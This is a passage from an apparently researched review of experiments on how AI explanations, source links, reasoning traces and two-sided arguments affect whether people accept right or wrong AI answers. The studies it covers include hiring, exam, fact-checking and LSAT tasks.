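Links to sources had a different effect from explanations. When Theta gave only an answer, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. The difference between the two effects was significant, so sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, though sensitivity reached only 0.15. Links also made people spend about 11 seconds longer on right answers and 30 seconds longer on wrong ones. This is what we would expect if some people noticed that an answer conflicted with the sources and tried to resolve the conflict, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer for that reason.

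Yet participants opened a source in only 25.8 per cent of the cases where they could. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one, while 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer as Theta the other 63 per cent. Those who didn't open one were right 24.2 per cent of the time. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were.

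Participants may also have taken unopened links as a sign of competence. Adding links to a correct answer with no explanation raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.50, more than adding an explanation did. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible because it had sources, and 29 said they had disagreed with Theta because it gave none. Judging answers by whether they had links worked reasonably well here because the links were real and mostly accurate, though one participant noticed a mismatch and wrote, "None of those sources talk about gorillas". Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might make a bad answer look trustworthy.

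Explanations partly undid the benefit of sources. When wrong answers came with links, adding an explanation raised agreement from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent. People also opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant. Users who have just read a plausible paragraph may see less need to look further. But people agreed with right answers most often when responses had both features, so removing explanations would also have a drawback when the AI is usually right.

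Other evidence suggests that people seldom open sources. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time on every system, and about 12 per cent of the time on ChatGPT, yet their satisfaction remained high. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that citations can replace scrutiny among doctors too. But its evidence on whether doctors resisted wrong advice is thin, because it comes from 48 decisions, only 23 of which involved recommendations with supporting citations.

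*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. Only 1.33 per cent of the chatbots' answers contained a written-out web address, although the records had lost some sources. Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of their replies, and both reactions were more common after answers with links. The links may not have caused these reactions, because people may ask for sources on topics they already doubt. The records also don't show whether anyone opened a link.

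Biswas and Lin also looked at answers with visible reasoning in two collections of conversations. In one, visible reasoning was associated more strongly with users disputing the answer than with users asking for evidence, and in the other the reverse was true. The collections covered different products and users, so it is hard to draw a general lesson from them.

### When an explanation contradicts itself

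A reader can reject the wrong explanation about Brazil using its own figures. Since 213 million is about half of 430 million, Brazil can't have more than two thirds of the population. One participant pointed this out, writing that the actual percentage was "closer to 50%". Kim and colleagues found such contradictions in 3 of the 12 wrong explanations and in none of the right ones. Another of the three included the claim that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64 per cent for skin and 83 per cent for the lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, but also included the fact that echidnas lay eggs.

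People agreed with wrong answers 83.3 per cent of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7 per cent when it contradicted itself, and 73.2 per cent when there was no explanation. Some readers therefore used the explanation to check the answer, but most still agreed with the wrong one, even though the contradictions were in short paragraphs and took no special knowledge to find. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanations without making people much better at rejecting wrong answers than they were with no explanation.

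These contradictions arose by chance when ChatGPT wrote the texts, and the researchers did not randomly assign them. All three belonged to particular questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less believable for other reasons. The other nine wrong explanations contained much less that could reveal their mistakes. For example, to reject the claim that gorillas have 3,000 to 4,000 hairs per square inch, a reader has to know better or look it up. The experiment therefore mostly tested explanations whose mistakes a careful reader couldn't find from the text alone. The explanation that more people had been to the Moon than to the trench is a partial exception, because it compared twelve astronauts with "fewer than 20" visitors to the trench, which neither supports nor contradicts its conclusion.

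Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) addressed the lack of random assignment in a later experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They gave 604 people the same set of questions. Every response had an explanation and none had sources. For each question, the researchers prepared consistent and contradictory versions of both the right and the wrong answer, then assigned them at random. One contradictory response correctly stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was completely banned. Agreement was 85 per cent for consistent responses and 62 per cent for contradictory ones, which is strong evidence that contradictions themselves make people less willing to accept an answer.

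Distrusting contradictory responses is useful only if contradictions tend to accompany mistakes. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, half of the contradictory responses gave the right answer, so someone who rejected them all would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. In the original experiment, only wrong answers came with contradictions, so anyone who noticed one had good reason to reject the answer.

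## Hiring decisions where the user knows something the model does not

Most people who doubted Theta's answers had little knowledge of their own to weigh against them. At work, users often know things that a model can't. For example, a manager who has interviewed a job candidate knows more than a model that has only the résumé, because the manager knows how the conversation went. If visible reasoning leads people to examine an answer, it should help them notice that the model has left this knowledge out. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tests whether it does.

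### The hiring task

The researchers preregistered the experiment and recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. About 61 per cent said they had some hiring experience. Each fictional candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Education ranged from a bachelor's degree at an ordinary college to a doctorate at a prestigious one, and experience from none to more than ten years. Personality fit represented what a manager learns by meeting someone.

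A logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of scores into a probability, generated the right answers:

- Log-odds of "hire" = constant + 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

Each extra point for education multiplies the odds that "hire" is the right answer by about 2.7, each point for experience by 3.3, and each point for personality fit by 4.5. Participants had to work out this pattern from ten past hiring decisions.

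In phase one, participants judged 20 candidates, and both they and the AI had only education and experience to go on. In phase two, participants judged another 20 and also saw personality fit scores for the new candidates and the ten past cases. The researchers told them that the AI still lacked these scores. The researchers had chosen the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit scores but less accurate than people with them.

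Participants first decided on each candidate alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, whether first or final, on top of a four-dollar base payment. They did not learn which decisions were correct until the end.

The recommendations came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Each participant saw one of three displays throughout:

- No reasoning: a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", then the recommendation.
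- Brief reasoning: one argument, then the recommendation.
- Extensive reasoning: three arguments, then the recommendation.

In the sample that the researchers print, the brief text has 61 words and the extensive one 177. Both open with the same argument.

### What a manager loses by deferring

The candidate in that sample scored 1 for education and 3 for experience, and Gemini advised against hiring them. According to the brief text, the company had turned down a past candidate with the same experience and a 4 for education, so hiring someone with less education would be difficult to justify.

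Now suppose that this candidate scored 5 for personality fit. Suppose also that "hire" is right half the time for a candidate with 3 in everything, which makes the constant −11.1. The log-odds are then −11.1 + 1 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 1.0, which is a probability of 73 per cent. The same calculation for the other fit scores gives:

| Personality fit | Probability that "hire" is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
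| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 73% |

If all five fit scores are equally common, hiring a candidate with this education and experience is right about 25 per cent of the time, so "don't hire" is good advice from a model that can't see the fit score. But for the candidate with a 5, that advice is right only 27 per cent of the time. A manager who always followed the AI on candidates with this education and experience would be right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for one who hired only those with a 5 for fit.

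In this example, Gemini's reasoning gave participants something to check, and an attentive one could have found a weakness in it. Four of the ten past candidates scored 4 for education. The company hired the two who scored 2 and 5 for experience but rejected the two who scored 3 and 4. Education and experience alone don't explain this pattern well, but personality fit could. In phase two, participants could see whether the rejected candidate in Gemini's argument had a poor fit score. If so, that rejection was no reason to turn down someone with a fit score of 5. The extensive text mentions the hired candidate with less experience, but only as another profile that the current candidate doesn't match.

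### More agreement and a smaller gain

The table shows how often participants' final decisions matched the AI's, and how many percentage points their accuracy rose from phase one to phase two.

| Display | Agreement, phase one | Agreement, phase two | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 |

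All three groups followed the AI less and became much more accurate once they had the private fit score. But in phase two, the groups that saw reasoning agreed with the AI more than the group that didn't, by 4.0 and 4.4 points, and their accuracy improved less. The differences in agreement are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both). The evidence for the smaller accuracy gain is fairly strong for extensive reasoning (p = 0.002) and weaker for brief reasoning (p = 0.042).

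The effects are small, since an extra 4.4 percentage points of agreement is less than one more decision in 20. Agreement of around 80 per cent is not by itself a sign of blind deference, because the AI and the participants shared two of the three scores. If the constant is the same as before, and all scores are equally common and independent, the best decision is the same with or without the fit score for about three quarters of candidates.

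Reasoning also helped in phase one, when people and the AI had the same information and the AI used it better. Chen and colleagues found that the extra agreement modestly improved accuracy. The last column of the table subtracts phase-one accuracy from phase-two accuracy, so a group that starts higher gains less even if it finishes at the same level. The extensive group gained 3.2 points less than the group without reasoning, partly because it started higher.

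The agreement figures suggest how large that part could be. In phase one, when people knew no more than the AI, the extensive group agreed with it 2.0 points more often than the group without reasoning. Unless the reasoning also helped people reject bad recommendations, the extensive group's gain in accuracy can't have exceeded 2.0 points. That leaves a real loss of between 1.2 and 3.2 decisions in every hundred in phase two, when people knew something the AI didn't.

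### Did the reasoning work as a persuasive cue?

Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning acts as a "powerful persuasive heuristic", meaning that people take its presence as a reason to trust the AI. Their best evidence is that agreement rose even though participants knew what information the AI lacked. Someone who evaluated the argument about the sample candidate would have seen that it covered only education and experience and left out the most important score. Participants had also just made their own decision with that score in front of them, so they can't have been adopting the AI's answer because they had none of their own.

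The comparison of brief and extensive reasoning also gives the theory some support. People who weigh arguments should usually find three more convincing than one, yet agreement was almost the same in both groups. But people who use length as a cue should also have agreed more with the longer text, as the uninvolved students did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result conflicts with that research. If the reasoning worked as a cue, people must have responded to its presence regardless of its length.

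The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer text also contained two more arguments. A cleaner test would present the same argument in 60 words to some people and in 180 words to others.

Participants in both groups may also have read much the same text. The reasoning appeared at 20 words a second, or 1,200 a minute, about five times the average reading speed that Brysbaert estimated. The brief sample appeared in about three seconds and takes about 15 to read, while the extensive one appeared in about nine and takes about 45. Participants had to wait for the AI to reach its conclusion, and a timer locked the buttons for the first five seconds, but they could then decide without finishing the text. The researchers used the animation to make sure that people read the reasoning, but it can't have ensured that. If many people read the opening argument and skipped to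 the conclusion, the two displays were nearly identical to them. That would explain why length made no difference, but we could then infer little about how people respond to long reasoning that they do read.

Agreement also can't show whether participants weighed the reasoning or ignored it. The researchers collected first decisions, which would show how often people abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, but they report only overall agreement in the final decisions. The first decisions matter because the reasoning could have changed them too. By phase two, participants in the reasoning groups had read 20 texts about how to judge people by education and experience. If they learned to judge candidates this way, they would have agreed with the AI more often without deferring to it. They may also have carried over a habit of agreeing from phase one, since everyone did the phases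 in the same order.

The texts were more persuasive than most raw traces. For the extensive version, the researchers asked a model to turn Gemini's full reasoning into three reasons for the final decision, written in the first person as if working things out in the moment. For the brief version, they asked for a clear and unambiguous decision. Chen and colleagues observe that real reasoning contains self-checks and signs of uncertainty, but these instructions would have removed many of them. The result looks like a reasoning summary but gives only one side's reasons, as a post-hoc explanation does. People might trust the AI less if they saw it hesitate between hiring and rejecting a candidate.

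The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of text makes people follow an AI slightly too often, but weaker evidence that they do so because they stop thinking.

### Persuasive wording and response times

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly or published a reply to it, but several researchers have tested similar explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of explanations while keeping their average length similar. In their preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They all saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter saw no explanation, and the rest saw one that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

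Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than predictions alone did. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. In an unplanned analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. These results fit the idea that having an explanation affects reliance more than how persuasive it is.

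Marusich and colleagues also measured how long people took to decide once the explanation had finished appearing. Those who saw the extremely persuasive texts took much longer than the others, and their times varied widely, which suggests that explanations don't simply cut deliberation short. They may have been thinking harder, catching up on text that had appeared too fast to read, or puzzling over the odd style, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate.

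Written reasons can also sway experienced judges. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 real proposals without AI, with an AI's recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. The reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often but led to no better decisions than recommendations alone. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the researchers now conclude the reasons discouraged evaluators from correctly overruling the AI. Evaluators were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, including some proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The researchers attribute this to persuasive text replacing independent checking, which is close to the explanation Chen and colleagues give.

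### Neglect of private knowledge without any reasoning

People can make poor use of what only they know, even when an AI gives no reasons. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) asked people to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm about the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. They therefore followed it too closely when they knew something important and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised their prediction errors by 20 to 61 per cent.

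In a second experiment, the researchers told people which information the algorithm used, and errors fell by 25 per cent. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for what they privately knew, which reduced errors by 34 per cent. A manager who did the same would start from the AI's assessment of a candidate's education and experience, then adjust it for personality fit.

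Chen and colleagues had told every participant which score the AI lacked, so the extra agreement in their reasoning groups was in addition to any averaging of the AI's judgment with the participant's own. A persuasive argument might strengthen the habit of averaging by making the AI's judgment seem more reliable. If so, people could follow the reasoning attentively and still fail to combine it properly with what they know.

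Explanations can also help people use private knowledge. In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), explanations complemented participants' private information and made their decisions more accurate, yet participants undervalued the explanations. In principle, an explanation of what an AI has considered can show users what they still need to add. Participants in the hiring experiment could learn little about this from the reasoning, because they already knew exactly what the AI had seen.

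People also sometimes trust an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people checking facts responded too little to an AI's predictions, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. So a person can think less because of an AI and still give its advice too little weight, which is another reason not to infer effort from agreement.

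Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might either resist an AI's reasoning or find its professional language especially convincing. A 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin conditions partly supports the first possibility. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a wrong AI diagnosis reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6 per cent on its own and by 21.1 per cent when it came with a written explanation. Primary care doctors were better at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis didn't measurably improve the doctors' accuracy, but their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

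## Science problems that users cannot solve themselves

The managers in the hiring experiment had information that the AI lacked, but people usually ask a chatbot about physics or maths when they can't work out the answer themselves. Palod and colleagues studied this situation with questions from the JEE, the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. They recruited people online who lacked the expertise to solve most of the questions and asked them to judge whether an AI's answers were right.

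Each participant saw eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and the AI was right about four of them. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it given more time, or couldn't solve the problem. Those who said they knew it gave their own answer. Everyone then saw the AI's answer and judged it right or wrong, earning a small bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had about 25 people and saw a different display.

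### Five displays for one problem

One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The AI chose π²/4 − 2, or about 0.47, which is right. The other options were π²/4 + 2, π² − e^(π/2) and π² + e^(π/2). The groups saw the following:

- Answer only: the AI's choice and nothing else.
- Full trace: more than 500 words in which the model recalls a trick for integrals of this kind, doubts it, derives it again and does the calculation. It then deliberates about the format in which to report the letter A.
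- Summary: a short text that names the trick and sets up a simpler integral. It then gives the result "after performing the necessary calculations", which it leaves out.
- One-sided explanation: an argument that the answer is right, with the working.
- Two-sided explanation: a similar argument, followed by reasons why the answer might be wrong. For this problem the reasons were all hypothetical. For example, if one step had come to −1 instead of 1, the answer would have been π²/4 + 2.

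A reader with some maths could have confirmed the answer without following any of this. The function never rises above about 0.55 and the interval is 3.14 wide, so the integral must be less than 1.8, while the other three options are above 4. A reader without that knowledge had to guess or judge the answer by how the text looked.

### How often people accepted right and wrong answers

The acceptance rates are the researchers' own. The other columns follow from them.

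| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

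Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept right and wrong answers alike. They call the two-sided explanation the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their figures for the full trace don't fit this conclusion. Seeing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. People who saw it had the highest sensitivity of the five groups, slightly above the two-sided group. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation better, because that explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, but sensitivity rose there too.

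The researchers also report what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3 per cent when users saw only the answer, 41.9 per cent with the full trace and 40.9 per cent with the two-sided explanation. Every display also did better than the answer alone on this measure.

With the two-sided explanation, people accepted more correct answers than with the answer only. They were no readier to accept answers in general, since the criterion was almost the same. The percentages correspond to 24 people in each group, with each group accepting 110 of 192 answers. Of those 110, 58 were correct with the answer only and 65 with the two-sided explanation. We would expect this pattern from better checking, but the difference is only seven answers.

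### Too few judgements to settle the matter

A rough calculation shows how much chance could have affected these results. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so its standard error is about 0.05. Dividing that by the height of the bell curve near its middle, about 0.39, gives a standard error of about 0.13 for each z value. The standard error is then about 0.18 for each d′, which combines two z values, and about 0.26 for the difference in d′ between two groups.

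The full trace beat the answer alone by 0.41, or 1.6 standard errors. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the trace might have helped a great deal or not at all. The interval for the two-sided explanation is nearly the same. The difference of 0.04 between the trace and the two-sided explanation is too small to show which is better. An experiment would need nearly 80 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.41.

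The calculation treats every judgement as independent, although each person made eight. Palod and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems, and found that the odds of a correct judgement were 28 per cent lower with the answer only than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032). But their direct comparison of the same two groups gives a difference of 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The regression results also include 15 comparisons, and a p-value of 0.032 is weak evidence among that many. All 15 compare some display with the two-sided explanation, so none tests the claim that traces don't inform. The regression showed no difference in accuracy between the trace and the two-sided explanation (p = 0.93).

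The choice of problems adds uncertainty. Half of the judgements concern the same four problems, so one unusually convincing or confusing trace among them could have shifted the results.

The d′ figures also assume equal spread, and *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that data often violate this assumption. If the data here violate it, some of the trace's apparent gain in sensitivity could be a greater readiness to accept answers. The comparison between the answer only and the two-sided explanation is safer, because the criterion hardly differed. Researchers can test the assumption with confidence ratings, which Palod and colleagues collected.

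### People who knew the answer and people who didn't

The familiarity question separates people who could compare the AI's answer with their own from those who could rely only on the display. The table gives the share of correct judgements. The numbers of judgements, in brackets, are not published but can be worked out from the percentages.

| Display | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
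|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

People who said they knew the answer did well with no explanation, presumably because they only had to see whether the AI agreed with them. The 63.6 per cent represents seven correct judgements out of 11, which is too small a sample to show that traces harmed them.

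The other two columns hold about 90 per cent of the judgements. Across both, people who didn't know the answer judged 47 per cent of the AI's answers correctly with the answer only, 55 per cent with summaries, 57 per cent with one-sided explanations, and 60 per cent with either full traces or two-sided explanations. The gap between 47 and 60 is larger than the overall gap because the answer-only group happened to include more people who knew the answers. It is also less likely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01 if each judgement is independent). But this comparison was unplanned, and 47 per cent is worse than guessing, so the answer-only group may have been unlucky.

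Accuracy was about 14 points higher with the trace for people who might have solved the problem themselves and 12 points higher for those who couldn't. If the trace helped because people checked the steps, the difference between the groups should have been larger. Readers who can't do an integral may still notice repeated expressions of doubt in the trace. That would help them if such expressions are more common when the model's answer is wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

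Palod and colleagues point out that summaries were the least useful kind of explanation for people who thought they might solve the problem. In the integral example, the summary left out the calculation that such a reader could have checked, which may explain this result. But each group had fewer than 100 judgements, so the ten-point gap between summaries and traces could easily be due to chance.

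Knowledgeable people can also get good results without scrutinising the AI's reasoning. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. The researchers suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it doesn't protect users who know nothing about a question when the chatbot is wrong.

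### When the reasoning seemed helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached that answer. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of one-sided post-hoc explanations, 72.4 per cent of two-sided post-hoc explanations, 64.0 per cent of trace summaries and 56.5 per cent of full traces.

When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 35.6 per cent of the time. The published percentages again allow a closer look:

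| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

Readers who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Those who were dissatisfied with the trace were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the idea that people stop looking further when a text satisfies them and become suspicious when it doesn't. But readers rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

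For two-sided explanations, the pattern was reversed. People judged 64.0 per cent of answers correctly when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9 per cent when they didn't, though the second figure is based on only 53 judgements. A two-sided text can be helpful without persuading the reader that the AI is right, which may explain the difference.

### Arguments for and against

Other researchers had already proposed showing users both sides. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes "evaluative AI", a design in which a system presents evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one.

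In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues tested an early version with 80 people and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool readers, such as the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, a second saw passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw both the passages and the explanation. A fourth group saw an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false, with no verdict. A fifth had no help.

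The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right.

| Display | Accuracy where the verdict was right | Accuracy where the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Seeing explanations for both sides made people more accurate when ChatGPT was wrong but less accurate when it was right. In a signal detection analysis that counted agreement with ChatGPT's verdict as acceptance, people became less inclined to agree (the criterion moved from −0.76 with one-sided explanations to −0.23 with both sides) but hardly any better at telling when ChatGPT was right (sensitivity went from 0.74 to 0.76). Sensitivity was higher with the Wikipedia passages, at about 0.9, but people took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute with a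 one-sided explanation.

The participants' comments suggest why two arguments didn't help more. In about 42 per cent of cases, people said they had chosen the side that seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT could be convincing on either. For example, one argument supported a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by repeating it, while the opposing argument correctly put him fifth. A reader who didn't follow baseball had no way to choose between them. In another 27 per cent of cases, both arguments reached the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. That agreement was a useful clue, but users might not get it from a more capable model.

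Participants' own knowledge wasn't always reliable. When they rejected a correct explanation, they most often relied on what they thought they knew, or on a guess. One participant remembered a tour of Alcatraz and wrongly accepted a claim about a music room for inmates.

At the rates Si and colleagues found, showing both sides gives better overall accuracy than showing one side only if the AI's verdicts are right less than 60 per cent of the time. In the exam experiment, the AI was right 50 per cent of the time by design. If participants in that experiment behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would judge 67 per cent of answers correctly with two-sided explanations, 72 per cent with one-sided explanations and 74 per cent with full traces. Two-sided explanations are therefore most useful where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does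 much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Recchia and colleagues also found that arguments for both sides helped mainly when the AI was wrong. They gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and told them that the AI was usually right. Half read arguments for both possible answers before chatting with the AI. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but they did not improve significantly more from their first answers. The AI alone was 75 per cent accurate, higher than either group. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the AI's answer was wrong.

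Results look better when two AI systems reply to each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar science and technology, with three turns each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent to 57.6 per cent after the debate. With a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for the right answer half the time, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 per cent to 48.8 per cent. The debate group started below chance, so part of its gain may be a drift back towards 50 per cent. Replies may still help in a way that two separate arguments do not, because each side can point out the other's mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also led to more accurate judgements of claims about COVID-19 than a single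 adviser did, while the adviser tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right.

One-sided explanations can help people catch errors when the question itself contains what they need to check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Adding the AI's explanation to its answer raised agreement with right answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and raised the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. Explanations did not have these benefits on visual puzzles. In a separate study of 27 people solving those puzzles, an explanation shown after the AI's answer made people more confident but no more accurate. The LSAT result comes from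 groups of only 20 people, but it makes sense that explanations would help more there, because readers can check an argument about a short passage against the passage itself. Most people can't check the solution to an integral by rereading the question.

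## Law school test questions with full or summarised reasoning

Fernandes and colleagues also used LSAT questions, giving ten to 559 people in the United States in a preregistered experiment published in May 2026. Unlike Palod and colleagues' participants, who only judged an AI's answers, these participants had to choose their own, with help from an AI they could message as often as they liked.

One question quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which of five statements was most like it. The options included "Jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big" and "The common good is not necessarily best for everyone". The shrimp statement is probably the best match, because it also denies that something has the quality in its name. If the AI chose the statement about the common good and gave its reasons, a careful reader could check those reasons against Voltaire's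 remark and see that the two statements share little more than the word "common".

### Three ways of showing the AI's answer

Each participant used one of three displays throughout:

- Answer only (187 people): the AI gave its choice and no reasons.
- Full trace (183 people): the AI's whole reasoning trace appeared, followed by a "Final Answer" button. Participants could press it to see the AI's choice or answer the question without it.
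- Summary (189 people): a short summary of the reasoning appeared, followed by the AI's choice in the same message.

The researchers added the button so that people would read the trace and form a tentative answer before they saw the AI's. In every group, participants had to send at least one message per question and wait for the reply to finish.

The researchers chose questions on which the AI would often fail. On its own it got 5 of the 10 right, so a participant who always copied its answer would also score about 5. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100. At the end they estimated how many questions they had got right. The researchers promised 40 pence to anyone whose estimate was exact, but in the end they paid everyone. The bonus gave people a reason to judge themselves accurately, but not to get more questions right.

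| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment, −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |
| Average length of session | 43 min | 51 min | 59 min |

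People who saw reasoning trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more, but they did not score higher. Those who saw the full reasoning got 0.72 fewer questions right on average than those who saw only the answer (p < 0.001). Those who saw a summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer.

### Did people think for themselves?

All three groups scored higher than the AI alone, so participants can't have just copied its answers. Even if participants in the answer-only group accepted every right answer the AI gave, they must also have correctly answered an average of at least 1.18 of the five questions it got wrong. For the full-trace group, the minimum average is 0.46. Some of these corrections may have come from the AI, since a participant who questioned its answer could have received a different one. In their discussion, Fernandes and colleagues say the full-trace group performed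 at the AI's level, but it did significantly better in their own statistical test.

The researchers report total scores, not separate results for questions the AI got right and wrong. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so if summaries made people follow the AI more, gains on some questions could offset losses on others. Suppose that people who saw only the answer solved 4.3 of the five questions the AI got right and 1.9 of the five it got wrong, and that summaries changed those figures to 4.7 and 1.4. The total would fall only from 6.2 to 6.1, which is close to what the researchers found. Similar total scores therefore don't show that summaries left people's reliance on the AI unchanged.

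There was also no group without AI. An earlier study led by Daniela Fernandes, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), gives some idea of how such a group might have done. In its second experiment, people answered 20 LSAT questions with or without ChatGPT. They averaged 9.71 correct answers without it and 13.31 with it, while ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65. The people with ChatGPT therefore did slightly worse than if they had copied all its answers. They also took 52 minutes on average, compared with 25 for those without it.

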